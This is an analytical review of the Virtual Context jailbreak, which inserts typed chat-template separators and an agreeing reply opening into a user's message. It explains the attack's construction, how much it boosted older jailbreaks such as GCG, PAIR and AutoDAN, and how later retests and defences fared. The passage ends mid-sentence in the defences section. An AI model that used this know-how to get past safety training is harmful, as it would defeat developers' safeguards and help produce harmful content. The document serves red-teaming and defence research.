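# Virtual Context: jailbreaks strengthened by special tokens in user input

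## How the attack makes a model take a user's text for its own

Virtual Context is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In an ordinary message, the attacker types the marker that normally separates a user's words from the model's reply, then writes the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Lehigh University posted the technique as a preprint in June 2024 and published it that November in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a major natural language processing conference. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) claim that the inserted marker leads a model to treat the attacker's text as its own output, and that this raises the success rates of four existing jailbreaks by roughly 40 percentage points.

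### From a conversation to a stream of tokens

A chat window shows two parties taking turns, but the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's questions and its own earlier replies as one continuous stream, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The stream is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. This cycle keeps no separate record of who wrote what, so the model must rely on cues in the stream to treat a user's words differently from its own.

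Two pieces of machinery build that stream. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The chat template is the layout that marks which text comes from the system, the user and the model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, a study of the weaknesses that templates introduce, describe the prompt for a single question in symbols. With ∘ for "followed by", it runs:

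b ∘ r₁ ∘ m ∘ e ∘ b ∘ r₂

Here b opens a turn, r₁ names the user, m is the message, e closes the turn and r₂ names the model. A user who asks "What is your favourite colour?" types only m. The serving software, which sits between the chat window and the model, adds the rest. The model begins writing after r₂ because replies followed r₂ in its training data. The text between the user's message and the reply, here e ∘ b ∘ r₂, is the separator, which Zhou and colleagues write as SEP.

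*MetaBreak* (2025), another study of attacks through template markers, explains that if the user then asks a second question, the software puts the first question and its answer before the new one, in the same template. The model therefore receives its own earlier answer as text between markers. It seems that an attacker who could reproduce the markers could also forge an answer the model never gave.

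The tokenizer determines whether a user can reproduce a chat template's markers. Many templates build these markers from reserved tokens, which are numbered vocabulary entries that developers set aside to show structure rather than carry ordinary text. In the vocabulary of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is number 32001, but it also has a written form that anyone can type. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, ran those characters through the tokenizer twice. With the default settings, the tokenizer produced the single number 32001, the same number the serving software would have inserted. With an option that splits special tokens, it produced six ordinary numbers, which stand for punctuation and pieces of a word. Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the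 default behaviour to SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a visitor types commands into a form field meant for data.

Some separators contain no reserved token. Vicuna, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues attacked, marks the start of a reply with a line break, the word "assistant" in capitals and a colon. A user who types the same text produces the same ordinary tokens, whatever the tokenizer's settings.

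### Why a reply that begins by agreeing tends to go on

The attacker follows the forged separator with an affirmative prefix, a few words that agree to a request, placed where the model's reply would begin. People knew the effect of such words before 2024, largely from prefilling, a feature of some programming interfaces that lets the caller write the first words of the reply for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* illustrates it with the question about a favourite colour. The caller supplies the start of an answer that picks green and ends at "because", and the model gives the reason. Developers used the feature to set an output format or keep the model in character. It also lets a caller begin an answer to a question that the model would otherwise have refused.

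In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) prefilled the first few tokens of a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge what Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote next. Without prefilling, the model almost never complied. Prefilling five tokens raised the attack success rate to 42.1%, and prefilling forty raised it to 57.0%.

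Qi and colleagues' explanation is that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Such openings prevent most harmful answers, even from a model with no safety training. The base model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the two models token by token along harmful answers, and found that they differed sharply at the start and much less further on. In the extreme case, a model could give the first word of a harmful answer a probability of zero but leave every later word as likely as before, so that it would look perfectly safe until someone else supplied the first word.

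Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through one. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model itself produces, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model rarely has a harmful reply to break off. When Qi and colleagues added 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, the attack's success rate with the same prefills fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because the added examples targeted exactly the gap they had described.

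Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason for the gap. They call a model autoregressively consistent if, for any small ε, there is a point in the reply after which it gives the next token of the text a probability above 1 − ε. This means that a reply keeps to the direction it has taken. Under this assumption, the training signal at late positions is small, because the gradient of the model's predictions is bounded by C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Once a refusal has begun, it already continues almost automatically, so training has little to adjust except the beginning. But the assumption is an idealisation. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token climbed steeply after the first positions, which supports the general tendency, but it levelled off around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is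 simply C and no longer guarantees that late gradients are small.

Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful phrase well inside a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful. An agreeing start is therefore one case of a broader pattern, in which the model continues whatever text immediately precedes its own writing.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused fewer than a quarter of requests after 100 prefilled tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages made unsafe tokens less likely far beyond the opening of the reply and improved resistance to prefilling. Still, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026)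 describes the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow".

### The construction in symbols

Zhou and colleagues start from an honest message. If the user's text becomes the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model receives:

BOS ∘ t₁…tₙ ∘ SEP

BOS marks the beginning of the sequence, and the software adds it and SEP automatically. In the attack the user's message I already contains a separator:

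I = (x ⊕ T) ∘ SEP ∘ O

The harmful request is x. T is an existing jailbreak, either a long fictional scenario with a slot for the request or a string of characters placed after it, and ⊕ stands for either way of combining them. O is the affirmative prefix, which in the main experiments was a stock phrase of agreement followed by the request again. Because T is optional, the technique can be added to another jailbreak or used alone. According to Zhou and colleagues, the typed separator "deceives the LLM during the tokenization phase", and the model then treats O as its own output and continues from it.

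The tokenizer can settle only part of this. It determines which numbers enter the stream, and whether the model then treats O as its own is a matter of what it learned in training. There is a larger difficulty, which appears as soon as one writes out the whole sequence. Zhou and colleagues stop at the user's message, but their own first equation supplies the rest. With the attacker's message in place of t₁…tₙ, the model receives:

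BOS ∘ (x ⊕ T) ∘ SEP ∘ O ∘ SEP

The last separator is the real one. The serving software adds it after every user message, even one that already contains a separator. The model therefore starts a new reply after the second SEP instead of continuing directly from O, which comes before that SEP as a forged turn.

With prefilling, the sequence is BOS ∘ x ∘ SEP ∘ O, and nothing follows O. If a caller in the colour example prefills the answer up to "because", the model's next words give the reason. A user who types the separator and the same half-sentence into the message box gets a new reply, which may continue with the reason or start again from the question. In the template of Jiang and colleagues, the software closes the user's turn after the forged words and opens one for the model, which leaves two assistant turns in a row, the first broken off mid-sentence.

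Jiang and colleagues tested the prefilling arrangement, which they called "message overflow", by putting the attacker's words in the field reserved for the model with no marker after them. On Llama-3-8B, starting the reply with three words of agreement raised the share of replies that a moderation model judged harmful from zero to 84.2%. Such results show the effect of an affirmative prefix at the true start of a reply. These results and the figures from Qi and colleagues do not carry over unchanged to Virtual Context.

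Research on shallow safety training gives a reason to expect the real separator to work against the attack. That training has most effect on the first tokens of a reply, and the second SEP returns the model to the start of a reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models' safety decisions rely heavily on information gathered in the template text between the user's message and the reply. Zhang and colleagues based a defence on a similar observation. They interrupted replies that were already harmful, inserted the header that opens an assistant turn, and let the model continue. Well-aligned models then mostly refused. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful prefill.

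Measurements of models' internal states support the same conclusion. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell harmful requests from safe ones before the reply began, but after an agreeing prefix its accuracy fell to little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also found harmful and harmless conversations harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written. But at a newly inserted header, their classifiers separated the two with more than 99.5% accuracy, so the information was still present after the prefix and the header made it detectable again.

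Their setup differs from the attack because they placed the header after long stretches of openly harmful text, and the signal grew clearer as that text grew longer. Virtual Context adds only a few words that promise an answer and contain none of it, which leaves less evidence of harm for the model to pick up at a new header. A forged agreement can also work as conversation history, by making a second agreement look like the natural next step. Ye and colleagues add another possibility, that models judge who is speaking more by style than by markers, so a cheerful agreement sounds like the assistant wherever it appears. In either case, the forged text would influence the model as part of an earlier turn, and the model would still have to write the opening of its reply itself.

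### What the attacker needs to know

Zhou and colleagues call their setting a complete black box, in which the attacker can send text and read the answers but knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or sampling settings. The attack also does not search for a working prompt. Zhou and colleagues count one pass through the model for their method, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for attacks that optimise a string of characters by gradient, but their count excludes any computation used to make T.

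Prefilling works only if the caller can write in the model's field, and a provider can block that. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a request with a prefilled reply returns an error. Virtual Context doesn't need this access, because the attacker writes only in the user's message.

The attacker needs to know only the separator. For open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, it is in the tokenizer's configuration. For closed models, the attacker has to guess. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues used the special tokens declared for GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, but could not confirm that the newer models recognised them.

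For separators built from reserved tokens, the attack as described also requires the serving software to pass on the typed marker and convert it into the reserved token's number. Willison wrote in August 2024 that many implementations failed to distinguish typed markers from reserved tokens. If the software splits the typed characters into ordinary tokens, the model receives only a look-alike of the separator, and any effect must come from the resemblance.

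## What the 2024 experiments tested and found

Zhou and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the main one, they tried four published jailbreaks on five models, first unchanged and then with the separator and an affirmative prefix attached. In the other, they used Virtual Context alone on plain harmful requests. The central claim, that the technique strengthens other attacks, comes from the main test, but it is hard to judge without the results for Virtual Context alone.

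### Models, requests and attacks

The five models were the open-weight Vicuna-13B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are long superseded, so the success rates reflect an early generation of safety training. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page lists that model as retired in March 2025, and OpenAI has scheduled even GPT-5 for shutdown in December 2026.

Zhou and colleagues drew 104 harmful requests at random from the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. They excluded duplicates, which Li, Zhou and colleagues had pointed out in *DeepInception* (2023). They used another 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct, which covers a broader range of harmful intentions, to test different sampling settings.

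The four older jailbreaks work in quite different ways. GCG, or Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of mostly meaningless characters after the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found such strings by swapping one token at a time, guided by the model's gradients, so as to minimise

−log p(y | x ∘ s)

where x is the request, s is the string and y is an opening that agrees to the request.

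*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable text that produces the same kind of opening. The algorithm starts from a jailbreak written by a person, has a language model reword it, and recombines sentences from the highest-scoring versions. PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and tries again. DeepInception (Li and colleagues) uses a fixed template instead of a search. The template asks for a story whose characters invent further stories, with the harmful request as the characters' goal.

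Two choices probably made the older attacks look weaker than they can be. Zhou and colleagues used the simpler version of AutoDAN, which stopped improving in Liu and colleagues' comparison while the full version continued to improve. They also reused prompts tuned to one model on others, where such prompts often work less well. They optimised the GCG strings on Llama-2 and reused them on the other four models, and did the same with AutoDAN prompts from the small Llama-2-7B on the models they treated as black boxes.

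### Three measures of success

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on a list of 37 phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies and statements that the model cannot help. A reply that contains any of them counts as a failed attack. The list closely resembles the one Zou and colleagues used for GCG, but Zhou and colleagues added some very common words, including "never" and "cannot". *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reprints the GCG list and gives the rule that an attack succeeds if none of the phrases appears in the reply. Phrase lists make mistakes in both directions. When Chao and colleagues checked the GCG list against three human experts, it counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the real ones.

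Matching is the share of replies that begin with the kind of agreement the attacker planted, again judged by a list of phrases. HarmScore is GPT-4's rating of how harmful a reply is, from 1 (harmless) to 5. Zhou and colleagues added this third measure because a reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless to an attacker.

### Gains and losses in combination

Averaged over the five models, the success rates were as follows.

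| Attack | ASR without Virtual Context (%) | ASR with Virtual Context (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 10.42 | 65.38 | 54.96 |
| AutoDAN | 37.52 | 74.61 | 37.09 |
| DeepInception | 55.84 | 73.88 | 18.04 |
| PAIR | 29.40 | 68.87 | 39.47 |
| Mean of the four | 33.29 | 70.69 | 37.39 |

The mean success rate more than doubled, from 33.3% to 70.7%. The abstract rounds this gain of 37.4 percentage points up to "approximately 40%".

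The gains were largest on the two models that had best resisted the older attacks. On GPT-4, the success rates of the four attacks rose by an average of 60.7 percentage points, with GCG rising from 0% to 74.04%. The average gain was 56.3 points on Llama-2, 28.1 on Mixtral, 23.2 on Vicuna and 18.8 on GPT-3.5. The older attacks already did better on the last three models, so they had less room to improve.

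Virtual Context made an attack less successful in two cases, both involving DeepInception. The success rate fell from 89.77% to 67.31% on GPT-3.5 and from 76.92% to 59.81% on Vicuna, and both drops are too large to be due to chance with about a hundred requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DeepInception's long template draws the model's attention away from the separator, and that such hand-written templates are easily disturbed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same template's success rate rose 69 points on Llama-2 and reached 88.46% on Mixtral, the highest rate of any combination.

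HarmScore, GPT-4's rating of how harmful the replies were, rose on average for every attack. The largest rise was for GCG, from 1.54 to 3.73. AutoDAN's score barely changed, from 3.41 to 3.43, although its success rate, the share of replies that got past the phrase list, doubled. HarmScore fell in four of the 20 combinations of model and attack. The largest fall was for AutoDAN on Vicuna, from 4.16 to 2.11, even though the success rate rose by five points.

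Part of the average gain may come from the attacks' low success rates without Virtual Context. Zhou and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 28.47% to 67.63% when Virtual Context was added, but Chao and colleagues had reported 88% for PAIR alone on a Vicuna model of the same size. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% when they transferred GCG strings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 20.19% and zero in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The studies used different requests, model versions and judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But an attacker who ran PAIR as well as its inventors did might gain much less from adding a separator than the table suggests.

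The table's average success rates follow from the figures for the individual models, but its averages for Matching do not. The correct Matching averages still give gains of 43 to 47 points for each attack, in line with the paper's claim of at least 40. Of the 40 success rates, 12 do not correspond to a whole number of requests out of the stated 104. DeepInception's 89.77% on GPT-3.5, for example, would fit 79 successes out of 88. Some of the comparisons may therefore rest on fewer than 104 requests, and the paper gives no reason for this.

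### Virtual Context on its own

Without any jailbreak, the models almost never answered the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues give an average success rate of 1.15%, though their figures for the five models average 1.36%. Adding only a separator and an affirmative prefix raised the average to 54.62%, well above GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR on their own and about the same as DeepInception. The one example they print also spells out the request letter by letter, and they did not measure the effect of that separately.

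| Model | Virtual Context alone, ASR (%) | Average of the four combinations, ASR (%) | Combinations that did worse than Virtual Context alone |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.04 | 72.7 | DeepInception, PAIR |
| GPT-4 | 43.31 | 75.7 | none |
| Vicuna | 71.15 | 64.7 | AutoDAN, DeepInception, PAIR |
| Mixtral | 34.62 | 70.4 | none |
| Llama-2 | 50.00 | 70.0 | GCG |

In six of the 20 combinations, Virtual Context alone succeeded more often than it did with the older jailbreak added. On Llama-2, for example, GCG with Virtual Context succeeded on 39.42% of requests, compared with 50.00% for Virtual Context alone. With samples of about 100, two success rates can differ by about 13 points through chance, and the only shortfall clearly larger than that was 18.8 points, for AutoDAN with Virtual Context on Vicuna. Still, the results on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna show no sign that adding the older attacks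 helped on average. On both models, DeepInception combined with Virtual Context succeeded less often than either did alone.

Virtual Context may strengthen other attacks less than the main test suggests. That test measures the boost as the difference in success rate between each older attack alone and the same attack combined with Virtual Context. But Virtual Context alone succeeds on more than half of the requests, so much of the difference could be its own success. The averages in the first table fit this reading. The four older attacks ranged from 10% to 56% without Virtual Context, but all landed between 65% and 75% with it. Adding an older attack to Virtual Context raised the average from 54.6% to 70.7%, a gain of 16 points.

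One way to look for a real boost is to imagine an attacker who sends two separate messages, one with the older jailbreak and one with Virtual Context, and who succeeds if either works. If the two attempts were independent, the published rates imply that this attacker would succeed 68.4% of the time on average. The combined messages managed 70.7%, which is hardly better. (The attempts are probably not independent, since some requests are easier than others. In that case two separate messages would do somewhat worse than 68.4%.)

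The results behind this average differ sharply between models. On GPT-4 the combinations reached 75.7%, whereas two separate messages would have given about 52%. On Llama-2 they reached 70.0%, against about 57%. The two techniques seem to reinforce each other on these models, and Mixtral shows the same pattern by a smaller margin. On GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, separate messages would have given 88% and 83%, far more than the combinations achieved. The claim of a general boost is therefore too broad. The evidence for it comes mainly from GPT-4 and Llama-2, the two most resistant models, and Zhou and colleagues had to guess the separator for GPT-4.

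The HarmScore results give even less support to combining attacks. Virtual Context alone averaged 3.82, higher than the average for any of the four combined attacks, and it scored higher than 14 of the 20 individual combinations. On Vicuna, Mixtral and Llama-2, adding any of the older jailbreaks lowered the score. GPT-4 was the only model on which all four raised it, and PAIR added only 0.01.

Virtual Context alone has been less successful on newer models. In a retest on four of them, *MetaBreak* reports an average success rate of 34.7%, compared with 28.0% for plain requests.

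### Prefix length, sampling settings and cost

Zhou and colleagues also tested affirmative prefixes of length 5, 10, 20 and 30 on Mixtral and Llama-2. The lengths were apparently counted in characters, since a single word of agreement counted as 5. A length of 10 gave the highest HarmScore on both models, 4.59 on Mixtral and 4.17 on Llama-2. They reason that a single word gives the reply too little direction, while a long agreement makes the model more likely to fall back on its safety training. The Llama-2 scores fit this explanation, falling to 3.22 at length 20 and 3.04 at length 30. On Mixtral the score fell to 3.26 at length 20 but rose to 4.01 at length 30, so the pattern is less regular than they suggest.

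Zhou and colleagues used MaliciousInstruct to test whether the success of Virtual Context alone depends on how the software picks each token. They varied three settings on Mixtral and Llama-2, one at a time. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, top-k limits the choice to the k most likely ones, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Under nearly all settings, the attack succeeded on at least 40% of requests on Llama-2 and 30% on Mixtral, so it evidently does not need one particular setting to work. It is less clear how much the separator contributed at each setting, because they report no results for plain requests under the same conditions, and earlier work had found that changing these settings can itself raise jailbreak rates.

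Virtual Context does take little computation when used alone, because it needs no search. To show how much computation this saves an attacker, Zhou and colleagues took one request from each of ten themes and tried it with the GCG strings made for the other 103 requests. Those strings mostly failed, and they concluded that an attacker would have to run GCG about a hundred times to cover the whole set. However, Zou and colleagues had described a version of GCG that optimises a single string for many requests and several models at once, which avoids most of those runs.

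The saving is even smaller compared with PAIR. Chao and colleagues found that a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

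## Whether the results support the claimed mechanism

Zhou and colleagues claim that the jailbreak works because the model treats the agreement planted in the user's message as its own words and continues from it. The success rates could be much the same if the model instead used the agreement as an example for a fresh reply, or if some other feature of the message made its safety training less effective. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about how the replies began, which tokens the models received and what else the messages contained.

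### How the replies began

The paper's most direct evidence is Matching, which measures how often responses open by agreeing. Adding Virtual Context raised Matching by an average of at least 43 percentage points for each older attack. But when Zhou and colleagues added Virtual Context to AutoDAN on GPT-4, the success rate rose from 19.32% to 84.23% while Matching stayed at zero.

The paper offers two explanations for AutoDAN's lack of gain in Matching on GPT-4. AutoDAN's prompts are long, and GPT-4 may not have recognised the special tokens borrowed from GPT-2. Length alone is a weak explanation, because the AutoDAN prompts were also long on the other four models, where the gain must have averaged more than 50 points, given that GPT-4 contributed nothing to the overall average.

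The borrowed tokens are a better explanation for the missing agreement, but they don't explain the higher success rate. If GPT-4 processed the separator as stray characters, the claimed mechanism wasn't operating, and something else in the message produced the 65-point gain. GPT-2 also predates chat templates, and its special token marks the end of a text, not a change of speaker. Yet GPT-4 showed the largest average gain of the five models, and Virtual Context alone did best on GPT-3.5, the other model attacked with borrowed tokens.

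Matching has a further problem as evidence that the model continued from the planted agreement. A model that did so would not need to repeat it. Its reply would start with the promised content, perhaps in mid-sentence, and Matching would usually miss it. A reply that opens by agreeing has probably started afresh, either imitating the planted words or agreeing as compliant replies often do.

High Matching is therefore better explained by the model beginning a new reply after the software's real separator than by literal continuation. I infer this from how the attack is constructed, and it conflicts with the paper's use of Matching as a sign of success. By the same reasoning, the Matching score of zero on GPT-4 does not refute the mechanism, because GPT-4 may have continued seamlessly or opened in a format that the AutoDAN prompt asked for. Determining what happened would require examining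 the replies.

### Whether the separator was a reserved token

Zhou and colleagues present Virtual Context as an attack that works through special tokens, but the role markers of Mixtral and Llama-2, like Vicuna's, appear to be ordinary text.

The clearest case is Mixtral. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* explains that the markers for the beginning and end of a string are special tokens, while the markers around a user's message "are regular strings". The base model's file, Mistral AI's *Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 / special_tokens_map.json* (2023), declares only a beginning, an end and an unknown token. Mistral AI's *Templates* lists the chat version of Mixtral 8x7B under the company's first tokenizer. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes a weakness in that tokenizer, which encoded role markers together with the rest of the text, so users could insert their own. Later versions gave the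 markers reserved numbers.

For Llama-2, daryl149's *llama-2-7b-chat-hf / tokenizer_config.json*, a user's copy of the settings for the smallest chat model, declares the same three tokens as the Mixtral file. Zhou and colleagues used the largest Llama-2 model, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a single format for Llama-2 chat models. The token numbers in hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* show that the marker closing a user's message is four ordinary tokens: a bracket, a slash, a few letters and another bracket. Meta's page lists the role markers under the heading "Special Tokens", which may be where the paper's wording came from. For Vicuna, jeffwan's *vicuna-13b / special_tokens_map.json*, another user's copy, also declares only those three tokens.

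The two users' copies may differ from the versions that Zhou and colleagues ran, but all these files and formats support the same conclusion. Together with the doubt about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they suggest that the paper does not establish, for any of its five models, that a reserved role marker entered the token stream.

This doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. Vicuna, Mixtral and Llama-2 learned to take turns from markers made of ordinary characters, so a typed copy may be as convincing as the real one, although its tokens can differ slightly. Hamel.dev shows that a bracket at the start of a Llama-2 marker becomes token 29961 or token 518, depending on whether the software joins the text before or after tokenizing it. But the explanation for the attack changes, because the tokenizer handles these characters like any others, and any confusion about who is speaking has to arise later, in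 the model. Experiments in 2026 varied a marker's token number and its appearance separately, which the 2024 tests did not do.

### What else the messages contained

The sample prompt in the appendix also disguises its text. Zhou and colleagues say this improves results, but they don't test its effect separately.

Their two main comparisons also add the separator and the agreement together. Other research suggests that changing a prompt's structure can weaken safety training even without a planted agreement. When Jiang and colleagues removed all the template's markers and left the harmful request unchanged, the share of replies that a moderation model judged harmful rose from zero to 50.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 22.9% to 55.6% on Mistral-7B. However, when they replaced Llama-3's template with OpenAI's, the share was only 0.2%, so an unfamiliar layout is not enough by itself. *Mind the Inconspicuous*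 (2025) reports that adding end-of-sequence tokens alone makes existing jailbreaks more successful. GPT-2's end-of-text token could have helped on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same way.

A cleaner experiment would compare four undisguised versions of each message: one with the separator, one with the agreement, one with both and one with neither. If the claimed mechanism is right, the agreement should have a much larger effect after a separator than without one.

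### Whether the measures capture harm

The paper measures ASR by checking replies for a list of refusal phrases. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2025) warns that this method can produce many false positives, and gives DeepInception as an example. Models rarely refuse DeepInception's prompts, but the prompts ask for fiction, so the replies tend to offer solutions too impractical to help an attacker.

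Jiang and colleagues counted successes both by the absence of refusal phrases and with a moderation model, and the two counts often differed widely. In one test on Llama-2, they combined a short planted agreement with ArtPrompt, a jailbreak that replaces sensitive words with pictures made of characters. None of the replies contained a refusal phrase, which gave a success rate of 100%, but the moderation model flagged only 15.8% as harmful. Counting refusal phrases can also understate success. On GPT-3.5, an agreement tailored to each request had a success rate of 30.2% by refusal phrases and 58.1% by the moderation model.

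The measured success rate also depends on which moderation model is the judge. When Meng and colleagues used two successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard to judge DeepInception on GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 23.5% with the older version and 62.7% with the newer one.

HarmScore, GPT-4's rating from 1 to 5, has weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues leave the rating prompt unclear, so it is hard to know what separates a 3 from a 5. GPT-4 was also one of the models attacked, so it rated its own replies.

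The published averages for AutoDAN suggest that at least one of the two measures was inaccurate. Without Virtual Context, AutoDAN had a success rate of 37.52% and an average HarmScore of 3.41. Even if GPT-4 gave every successful reply the maximum score of 5, the replies that the phrase list counted as refusals would need to average about 2.5 to produce that HarmScore, well above the score of 1 for a harmless reply. Unless HarmScore covers only some of the replies, either GPT-4 rated many refusals as harmful or the phrase list counted many harmful answers as refusals.

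The second possibility is plausible, because the list includes some very common words that can easily occur in a long, compliant answer. If so, AutoDAN was already succeeding more often than the paper reports, and Virtual Context added less than the 37 points credited to it. That would also explain why the average HarmScore barely moved while the measured success rate doubled. I inferred this from the paper's averages, and checking it would require reading the replies.

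### What other studies found

Jiang and colleagues provide good evidence for one part of the mechanism, that a planted agreement makes a model more likely to comply. In their prefilling tests, a short, fixed agreement raised the share of harmful replies, as judged by the moderation model, from 3.7% to 89.4% on Vicuna-7B, from 2.1% to 83.5% on Gemini Pro and from 6.3% to 51.0% on GPT-3.5. The share was lower on Anthropic's models, at 8.5% for Claude 2.1 and 24.2% for Claude 3 Opus, though it reached 83.1% on Claude 2.1 when the agreement was tailored to each request.

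They also found that a planted agreement could strengthen older jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, the tailored agreement alone succeeded on 20.8% of requests. Adding it raised GCG's success rate from 32.9% to 68.3%, ArtPrompt's from 5.8% to 67.7%, and that of GPTFuzzer, which generates prompts by repeatedly mutating older ones, from 7.3% to 41.7%. Sending the jailbreak and the agreement as two independent attempts would have given about 47%, 25% and 27%, so the two reinforced each other. The short agreement was less reliable. It succeeded on 36.4% of requests alone but on only 24.0% with GPTFuzzer. Similarly, some of the older jailbreaks made Virtual Context less successful on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

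In these experiments, the attacker controlled the end of the template, whereas in Virtual Context the software controls it by automatically wrapping the user's text. *MetaBreak* attributes the technique's weakness on online services to this wrapping. The wrapping breaks up the forged conversation, so success depends on how the model completes it. But the retest ran on four open-weight models that the researchers hosted with Ollama, a program for serving models, rather than on live services. It used 440 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model counted a reply as a success only if it gave substantial help with the request.

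The retest also included Jiang and colleagues' short planted agreement, but this time the software's own wrapping interfered with it. For Virtual Context, the researchers read 44 replies from each model to see whether the model had continued from the planted agreement.

| Model | Plain request, ASR (%) | Planted agreement of Jiang and colleagues, ASR (%) | Virtual Context, ASR (%) | Virtual Context replies that continued the agreement (%) |
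|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.6 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.3 | 37.7 | 31.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.2 | 10.2 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.7 | 37.7 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Average | 28.0 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 14.8 |

The planted agreement had almost no effect once the wrapping interfered. This supports the view that the second separator matters, although the models and requests differ from those Jiang and colleagues used.

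The comparison also suggests that the disguise may account for much of the gain. The planted agreement, as retested, amounts to Virtual Context without the disguise, just a marker and an agreement. The version tested as Virtual Context followed the disguised example in Zhou and colleagues' appendix, and only that version clearly beat plain requests, on Gemma-2 and Phi-4. However, the two versions may have differed in other ways, and *MetaBreak* does not test the disguise separately.

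The Phi-4 results support the claimed mechanism best. About half of the replies continued the agreement, and the success rate rose by 21 points. (The exact share is uncertain because the three categories for Phi-4 add up to 45 replies, but there were only 44.) The Llama-3.3 results count against the mechanism. The model worked out the disguised text in 88.6% of cases but never continued the agreement, which suggests that it processed the planted words as part of the user's question. On Gemma-2, the success rate nearly doubled although none of the 44 replies continued the agreement, so at least some of that gain probably had another cause.

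The Qwen figures are harder to reconcile. Only 9.1% of the sampled replies got past the disguise, yet the judge counted 31.1% of all replies as successes. A random sample of 44 would rarely differ this much from the full set, so the judge may have counted replies that did not really answer. The researchers checked the judge by hand and concluded that it probably overstated the success rates of most methods other than their own.

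The wrapping cannot be the only reason that Virtual Context did worse in the retest than in 2024. Services such as OpenAI's also apply a template to each message, and Zhou and colleagues still reported high success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer safety training probably contributed, and the stricter rule for counting successes may have too. The benchmarks also differ, since SORRY-Bench includes much milder requests than AdvBench. Llama-3.3 answered 80% of the plain SORRY-Bench questions on ethical belief and all of those on religion. The retest's average is therefore better compared with the retest's figure for plain requests than with the 2024 average.

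A forged agreement can still influence some models as part of an earlier turn. Meng and colleagues built an attack around such an agreement. With the older Llama Guard as judge, they measured success rates of 90.6% on Gemma-2-9B, 57.1% on Llama-3-8B and zero on Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that developers had patched the weakness in the newer Llama. On Llama-3-8B, removing another component of the attack cut the rate to 1.0%, so the agreement was far from sufficient there.

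None of this settles whether Virtual Context still strengthens other jailbreaks, because the retest covered Virtual Context alone.

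## Which defences work and what they leave open

Zhou and colleagues tested Virtual Context against several general defences. None of these addresses the separator itself, although whoever runs the model controls how the software encodes it. Later studies measured how much that control helps as a defence.

### The defences in the 2024 paper

Some filters reject prompts that do not look like natural text. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For n tokens it is:

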